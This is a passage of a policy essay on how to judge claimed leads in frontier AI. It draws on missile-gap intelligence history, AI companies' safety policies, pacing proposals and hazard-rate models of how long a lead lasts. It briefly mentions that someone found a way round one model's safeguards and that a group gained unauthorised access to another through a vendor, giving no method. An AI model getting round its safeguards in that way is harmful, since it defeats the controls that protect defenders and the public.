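The CIA's own history of the missile gap attributes the mistaken estimates to thin evidence and the United States' limited experience with missiles, not to the services' interests. The agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. In a briefing note drafted in February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent admitted that the evidence on missile production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal".

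In both 1948 and 1960, analysts relied on their beliefs about the Soviet Union where they lacked evidence. In 1948 they had found no rich Soviet uranium deposits and assumed that none existed. In 1960 they assumed that the Soviets had many missile sites, though they had found none beyond the test range. The 1960 assumption was partly excusable, because the U-2 had covered only part of the country.

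People can also count only the adversaries they know about. Suppose that three rivals will catch up in four, eight and twelve months, and the leader hasn't noticed the first. An analyst who makes no other mistake will claim a lead of eight months when the true lead is four. Overlooking a rival can make a lead look longer but never shorter. An AI developer that watches only the companies that publish their results risks this error.

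Another mistake is to assume that a rival will follow the same path as oneself. American analysts saw the Soviets testing their first ICBM and expected them to deploy it widely, as the United States was doing with Atlas. The Soviet missile was reliable but cumbersome, and around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one. In AI, a company that got ahead by training ever larger models might be surprised by a rival that improves an existing model cheaply, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

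Still, one's own experience is often the best guide. The American timetable for the atomic bomb would have predicted the Soviet one quite well. CIA analysts also calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and were baffled to find no sign of these workers. They would have done better to trust the calculation and doubt that the missiles existed.

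People can also err in either direction when they compare themselves with others. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy showed that people tend to overrate themselves relative to others on easy tasks and underrate themselves on hard ones. They argue that people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's, so their guesses about others stay closer to the score they expected beforehand. Suppose everyone expects a typical quiz score of 5 out of 10. If everybody then scores 9 on an easy quiz, a person might guess 8 for themselves and 7 for others. If everybody scores 1 on a hard quiz, the guesses might be 2 and 3.

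The missile gap fits this pattern. Building an ICBM was hard, and American launch failures were public while Soviet ones were secret, so Americans could easily imagine that the Soviets were doing better. The atomic bomb is an exception, because it was at least as hard to build and the Americans greatly overrated their lead. The experiments tested individuals on quizzes, so they are only suggestive evidence of how governments or companies judge their rivals.

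An agency's errors can also change direction while its interests stay the same. After 1961, American analysts underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force, according to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. The Air Force still wanted a large budget as much as before. Perhaps the analysts were overcorrecting for having overestimated Soviet missile strength during the missile gap.

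### Why a self-serving claim may still be true

Listeners who focus on a speaker's motives can easily discount a claim too much. The people with the biggest stake in a claim often know the most about it. In April 2026 hardly anyone outside Anthropic could test Mythos Preview thoroughly. Later tests by outsiders supported the company's claim that the model was much better at building exploits, so it would have been wrong to dismiss that claim as marketing.

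Outsiders with less to gain aren't necessarily more accurate. Soon after the announcement, the blogger foxphilip guessed in *5 Takes on Mythos* that open-weight models would take one to two years to catch up, which was longer than Amodei's estimate for China. Within five months, Anthropic judged an open-weight model comparable. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, a podcast host who doesn't sell the model, regretted having said that Mythos could "break into almost any computer on Earth".

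Some speakers also stand to lose or risk something by making a claim, so the simple model of cheap talk doesn't fit. foxphilip argues that a company that has spent more than $1 billion training a model would be unlikely to withhold it just for publicity. Anthropic also published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of reports on flaws it had not yet disclosed, so anyone can check that the reports match when it releases them. Wiblin points out that Anthropic's credibility will suffer if it can't back them up.

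These are good reasons to believe that Anthropic thought the model was dangerous and that it had found the flaws. They are much weaker evidence about the length of its lead. A hash can prove that a company knew of a flaw in April, but not that a rival didn't know of it. Anthropic also made only a limited sacrifice by withholding the model, because it released one of the same class to the public two months later.

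American securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about important facts, so an executive has good reason not to invent a test result. But the law partly protects many forecasts that carry suitable warnings, and courts often treat vague boasts as mere sales talk. An executive who says that rivals are "far behind" therefore runs less risk than one who gives a false benchmark score. The law may make specific claims more accurate, but it may also encourage speakers to be vague.

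During the missile gap debate, Eisenhower made a self-serving claim that was true. In August 1958 he told Symington that the senator's Air Force sources could not know everything that people higher up knew. This sounded evasive, and it suited a president defending his own defence budget. But Eisenhower did know more, because he had the U-2 photographs and data from a radar in Turkey. He could not mention either, so Symington could not tell whether the denial was well founded.

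## How AI governance should discount a claimed lead

Officials and companies often have to act on a claimed lead long before anyone can check it. A flat rule, such as halving whatever the speaker says, would not help them much. It would have improved the CIA's 1948 estimate of the Soviet bomb but made the missile gap look even more urgent. The right discount depends on what people will do with the claim and which mistake would do them more harm.

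### Which decisions rest on a lead

Restricted release, as in Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, is the approach that depends most directly on a lead. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that restricting a model "only buys time". AISI likewise treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes a broader version of this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Her "adaptation buffer" is the limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. It is similar to the defenders' window but can start earlier, because people may foresee a capability before any model has it. Society can therefore lengthen the buffer by slowing the capability's spread or by forecasting it sooner. Toner thought the buffer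 had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since developers' own tests showed that such models were close.

Toner prefers this approach to trying to stop the spread permanently, because the cost of reproducing any given capability keeps falling. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI gets less feasible as more companies develop it. But Toner accepts that a buffer could be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

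Toner distinguishes policies that address a fixed capability, such as a model's ability to help a novice attack a power grid, from policies that address the frontier. For the first kind, a policymaker needs to know how long a rival will take to match today's model, and for the second, how far behind the rival will be at each later date.

Export controls on chips are a frontier policy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also argues that a close race would pressure companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and that talks with China on safety are most promising when the American lead is large. Both arguments depend more on how much the controls would add to the lead than on its current size, so supporters of the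 controls should have to forecast how much they would add.

A developer might also use its lead to pause for safety research while its rivals catch up. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks this is Anthropic's real plan and expects the company to have less than a month's lead to use. The relevant lead is over the nearest rival, which may well be American, so an estimate of the lead over China would be the wrong number to use.

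### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The pledge had always been less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

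Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed if it is ahead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must also have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts until Anthropic can make that argument, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

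This clause gives Anthropic a reason to understate its lead, since it doesn't have to wait if it doubts that it is ahead. Anthropic also judges whether the evidence is clear, and the policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant". The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so, but only the clause commits it to waiting.

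The policy has a better safeguard for the related argument that a model adds little risk because rivals' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead when the risk across the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

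The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also had a clause that depended on rivals, but on what they released rather than on who was ahead. It allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protections. OpenAI first had to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders can check a release much more easily than a belief about who is ahead, so they could hold OpenAI to this clause more easily than Anthropic to its own.

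### How much of the lead would pacing use up?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing AI progress so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown was possible without giving up the American lead.

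On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation and announced some voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, and Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that it had delayed some training. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

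Amodei proposes, among other measures, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled how much this would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Lifland also modelled Anthropic's own steps, a 14-day trial waiting period and a six-week delay to one training run. The table compares these delays with the median length of the ten completed American leads over China on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is six and a half months.

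| Slowdown | Estimated delay | Share of a 6.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | 1% to 2% |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks | 7% to 14% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months | 31% to 77% |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 12 to 24 months | About two to four times the lead |

The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that companies maintain the periods throughout and apply them to every improvement. Even so, the steps Anthropic has taken are so small that it makes no difference to them whether the United States is three months ahead or nine. It matters a great deal for the longer waiting period, which could use up the whole lead if that lead were three months.

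No lead measured so far is long enough for the extra year or two. That would require slower Chinese progress, an agreement with China, or the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes tighter controls could produce by 2028. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so international coordination is probably necessary. Both can be right about the lead, because they disagree mainly about how much time safety requires.

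The shares in the table may also be too high. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If China lost half a month for every month of American delay, a five-month delay would use up only two and a half months of the lead.

### A procedure for discounting a claim

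A listener who has to act on a claimed lead can work through four steps.

1. Restate the claim as a dated event that would prove it wrong.
2. Compare the date with outside measurements of earlier leads.
3. Add the ways of catching up that the claim leaves out.
4. Plan on a point in the resulting range that suits the decision, not automatically on the middle.

The first step often shows that a claim is incomplete. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Amodei's argument by asking which capabilities the United States should lead on, by how much and for how long. If someone says on 1 January that "we are a year ahead in hacking", the claim might become "no open-weight model will score 57% on ExploitBench before next January". A speaker who meant something else can propose another event.

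Converting a claimed lead into dates makes it possible to notice when the estimate is wrong, which is harder with a phrase like "seven months behind". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, used an estimate that China was seven months behind to project that Chinese models could match Claude Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos Preview by November "or sooner". In AISI's tests, Chinese models released in June and July had already matched Opus 4.6 on some hacking tasks. For those tasks, the September date was two or three months too late, so anyone relying on the November date had reason to doubt it by midsummer.

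For the second step, past leads give a rough lower limit on how long a lead will last, without any theory of how rivals catch up. The shortest of the ten completed leads on Epoch AI's index lasted 3.8 months. If the next lead is like the others, it has a one in 11 chance of being the shortest of the 11, and so about a 91% chance of lasting longer than 3.8 months. But only six Chinese releases ended those ten leads, and counting the leads as six independent cases lowers the chance to 86% (six in seven).

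The third step matters because people who claim a lead usually assume the rival will develop the capability itself. The rival might instead steal the model, distil it, hire people who built it or get round export controls. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Such access is less serious than having a copy of the model because the developer can cut it off, but the developer has no lead over that group while the access lasts.

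### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer says its rivals will probably need a year to match its new model, and suppose a year is a fair median for independent development. The simplest model of the claim is a constant hazard rate, meaning that a lead which still exists has the same chance of ending in any month. With a hazard rate of λ a month, the chance that the lead lasts at least *t* months is e^(−λ*t*). The median is therefore 0.693 ÷ λ, so a 12-month median implies a rate of 0.058 a month.

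Suppose that theft or leakage has a hazard rate of 0.019 a month, or about a 20% chance over a year. If the two risks are independent, their rates add up to 0.077 a month, and the median falls to about nine months (0.693 ÷ 0.077).

A defender may want a period that the lead is 90% likely to outlast. That period is 0.105 ÷ λ, or 1.8 months for independent development alone and 1.4 months with theft included. The claimed year shrinks to six weeks mostly because the defender wants to be 90% sure instead of 50% sure. Theft accounts for less than half a month of the reduction.

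But six weeks is too pessimistic, because a constant hazard rate exaggerates the early risk. It means a rival that is still behind is as likely to catch up in the first month as in the twelfth, although the rival may need months to train and test a model. The record of ten leads on Epoch AI's index fits this objection. With a constant hazard rate and a median of six and a half months, a third of leads would end within 3.8 months, but none ended sooner than that.

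A better model includes a minimum catch-up time. Suppose no rival can develop the capability independently in the first six months, and the hazard rate is then constant at 0.116 a month, which keeps the median at 12 months. Theft can still happen from the first day.

| Assumptions | 90% sure of | 80% sure of | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, independent development only | 1.8 months | 3.9 months | 12 months |
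| Constant hazard, with theft | 1.4 months | 2.9 months | 9.0 months |
| Six-month minimum, independent development only | 6.9 months | 7.9 months | 12 months |
| Six-month minimum, with theft | 5.5 months | 6.8 months | 10.3 months |

When theft is included, the minimum raises the cautious (90%) estimate from 1.4 months to 5.5, but the median only from 9.0 to 10.3. With the minimum, all of the risk in the first six months comes from theft, so guarding the model well is the only way to make that part of the lead safer.

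But a minimum estimate of a lead is justified only if the listener knows roughly where the rival stands. When Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that China was six months behind, a Chinese company was a week from releasing a model that ended two American leads. If there is a one in ten chance that a rival already has the capability and hasn't said so, nobody can be 90% sure that the lead will last for any given period, whatever the hazard rate.

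### Different decisions need different discounts

The 90% in the example is a choice, and it should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose each month that defenders finish too late does nine times as much harm as each month they finish too early. The plan that does the least harm on average is then to finish by the date that the rival has a one in ten chance of beating (1 ÷ (1 + 9)). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the median is the right date.

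Defenders should assume a short lead, because being late usually harms them far more than being early. They should also plan backwards from when the lead ends. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial systems, such as power grids and water plants, installed security updates at least monthly. In most sectors, they did so quarterly or less often. An operator that updates every three months and wants to be protected by 5.5 months needs the fix to be available within 2.5 months. If the cautious estimate of the lead is 1.4 months, a quarterly schedule is too slow, and the operator should use the time to disconnect vulnerable machines from the internet.

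Defenders also can't safely wait until the lead has ended to update. According to IAPS, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a confirmed attack using it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

The opposite mistake is possible when a developer or government says its lead is too small for it to slow down. Assuming a short lead isn't cautious in this case, because it can cause a company to skip safety work for no reason. During the missile gap, Americans paid for extra missiles to close a deficit that didn't exist. A developer that wants to drop a three-month safety test because it says a rival is weeks behind should have to name the rival, the capability and the evidence, just as it would if it claimed to be two years ahead.

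Listeners must also avoid treating a planning figure as a best guess. An official whose median estimate is that a rival will catch up in nine months might reasonably tell hospitals to prepare for it to happen in six weeks. If a newspaper then reports that the government thinks the rival is six weeks behind, the precaution becomes an argument for racing. Agencies should publish both figures and say what each is for.

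Whether Anthropic's clause on being ahead requires a delay can depend on how the company handles uncertainty. Suppose that "soon" means within six months, that "clear evidence" means 90% confidence, and that the company's median estimate of the time a rival would take to develop such a model independently is 12 months. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that no rival develops one within six months is only 71%, so Anthropic wouldn't have to delay. If rivals need at least six months, the chance is 100% and Anthropic would have to delay, even though its median estimate is still 12 months. Anthropic could fix much of this by defining both terms before it has such a model and by asking someone else to make the estimate.

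### Objections to discounting

There are too few past claims to support a fixed discount, and no single multiplier fits them all. The ratios of actual to claimed lead in nuclear intelligence run from 0.2 for the CIA's 1948 estimate to above 2.4 for its forecast of Soviet missile launchers, and the median for five recent claims about AI was 1.1. The procedure partly avoids this problem because it relies on how long similar leads lasted instead of on how wrong similar speakers were. But it still needs a hazard rate for theft, which nobody can estimate well from a handful of known cases. A listener should try several rates, because the answer is quite sensitive to this number and the number is partly a guess. Doubling the theft rate in the example would cut the 90% figure with the six-month minimum from 5.5 months to 2.8.

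Discounting too heavily can also waste a real lead. If officials decide that a model will spread within weeks whatever they do, they may not bother to organise defenders, or may restrict the model so tightly that defenders can't use it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how, on 12 June, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after learning of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found the rule so hard to comply with that it withdrew both products. American defenders lost access too, though their lead over China had not shrunk.

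The Stimson Center also objects more broadly that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and draws money and attention away from making systems more resilient. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The objection is a strong argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against a short delay that defenders use well. The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

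Outsiders can't see unreleased models, so their measurements compare only what companies have published. Anthropic's pause on general releases will make those measurements less informative. If the company keeps improving its models in private while Chinese companies keep publishing theirs, its measured lead will shrink even if its real lead grows. People who want to race could then cite the smaller lead as proof that pacing had failed. Anyone using public scores during a pause should treat them as a lower limit on the leader's ability.

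### Making later claims easier to check

Giving evaluators confidential access solves part of this problem. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators could record the date a model first passed a given test, months before the public heard of it, and outsiders could later measure the lead from that date. If the same group worked inside two American companies, it could also tell a regulator whether one was ahead of the other without revealing how either model worked.

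The access would have to cover the right models and questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on its coverage of unreleased models. But the company's policy requires outside review of such reports only if its trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers assess the company's reasoning about risk and are not required to estimate its lead, though adding that question would take little extra work.

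A lead is the difference between what American and Chinese companies have, and evaluators in American companies still can't see what the Chinese companies have. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI development. Unless such talks succeed, estimates of the Chinese side will depend on published models and intelligence, so they should have wider margins of error than estimates of the American side.

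Recorded forecasts would help to show whose estimates deserve trust. Before announcing a lead, a company or agency could give an outside body the dates by which it thinks its rival has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of catching up on a named test. Anthropic already does something similar for its own work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal, set in February 2026, to match the combined performance of all participants in its public reward programme at finding ways round its safeguards. The company set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It reported reaching the goal on 6 October.

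That record is useful but easier to produce than a forecast about a rival, because Anthropic controlled the work, judged the result and gave no number for its confidence. Forecasts of leads will also accumulate slowly. Even if five companies and agencies each filed four a year, reaching a hundred would take five years. Until then, the main benefit would be that speakers had to state the event and the date, and couldn't quietly change either.

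Disclosing who paid for a test is the easiest remedy but probably the weakest. Anthropic's policy goes further for its outside reviewers. They must have no financial interest in the company, and they shouldn't be teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. A group that gets 90% of its income from AI developers might still qualify. It would help to publish the share of each reviewer's income that comes from AI developers, and to list every test the developer commissioned so that readers can see how many results it withheld.

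Some decisions need no forecast if they depend on a measured event. A developer could promise to keep a model restricted until an open-weight model reaches a stated score on a test run by a government institute. Nobody would then have to trust the developer's account of its lead. OpenAI's proposed limits need such a measure, and the company has suggested perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Any published trigger can be gamed, so the institute should keep some of the test's tasks secret and replace them regularly.

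A trigger set at the leader's own level also comes too late for defenders, who need time to act, but it could be set lower. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, so a warning might go out when any Chinese model passes half of that, 28.6%. Kimi K3 passed that threshold when it was released on 16 July 2026, scoring 32%. GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, became free to download about six weeks later. Six weeks is enough for an emergency update but not for a quarterly one, so defenders would still have needed a forecast to know they should start in the spring.
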